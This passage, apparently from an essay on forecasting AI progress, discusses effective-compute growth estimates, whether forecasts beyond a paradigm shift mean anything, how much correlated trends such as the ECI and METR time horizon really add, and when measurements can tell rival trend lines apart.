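- a 20% chance of about 30-fold growth
- a 20% chance of about 1,000-fold growth

These figures leave out measurement error and ordinary shocks, so the true range is wider. The sizes of the breaks are also invented, but a forecaster who writes them down gives others specific numbers to dispute.

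### Is a forecast beyond a change of method worth anything?

Genewein and colleagues consider it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects. They call forecasts beyond such a shift "quite vacuous" because nobody knows how much compute, data or energy the new method will need. They describe four routes to AI that outperforms large groups of human experts, and say that only one of them, further scaling, has past data to which forecasters can fit a model.

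Growth in effective compute is hard to forecast over long periods, even without a change of method. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then round down. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. But they also cite an estimate of about 6 for algorithms, which would double the yearly growth factor and make the ten-year total about 1,000 times larger.

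*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* takes a more favorable view of extrapolating trends. It accepts that extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, but argues that a forecaster should be more confident when several independent trends agree. Its examples are growth in compute, how quickly models reach top scores on benchmarks, and the length of tasks that AI can complete.

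Agreement between trends adds more confidence when the trends are more independent. If three forecasts have equally large but unrelated errors, averaging them cuts the typical error by 42%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 7%, and even an unlimited number of such forecasts would cut it by only 11%. The ECI and METR's time horizon measure many of the same models, mostly on tasks that a program can grade, so their errors are probably closely related. According to the review, forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

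A change of method can also affect several trends at once, as happened with reasoning models. Agreement between trends is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving now than of whether the pace will last. The ECI and the time horizon could both flatten in the same month if the AI method driving them stopped improving.

"Quite vacuous" seems right for forecasts of what the next method will be or how much compute it will need, but too strong for forecasts of overall progress over a few years. The old ECI trend, for models without reasoning training, was about 28 points too low by November 2026, but it still gave the right direction and, in this case, a minimum. Over a decade, progress could break from the trend several times in either direction, so an old trend may not give even the right direction or a minimum.

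The two reports give similar practical advice. Genewein and colleagues recommend using several different models, tracking key indicators and revising forecasts often. The review suggests deciding in advance which results should trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Otherwise, people can explain away each surprising result as noise.

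The timing of these checks also matters. Starting from 40 hours, the seven-month trend predicts a time horizon of 72 hours after six months, and the 3.6-month trend predicts 127. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a result of 95 hours would fit both. After a year, the predictions are 131 and 403 hours, which are far enough apart that a single result could rule out at least one of them.
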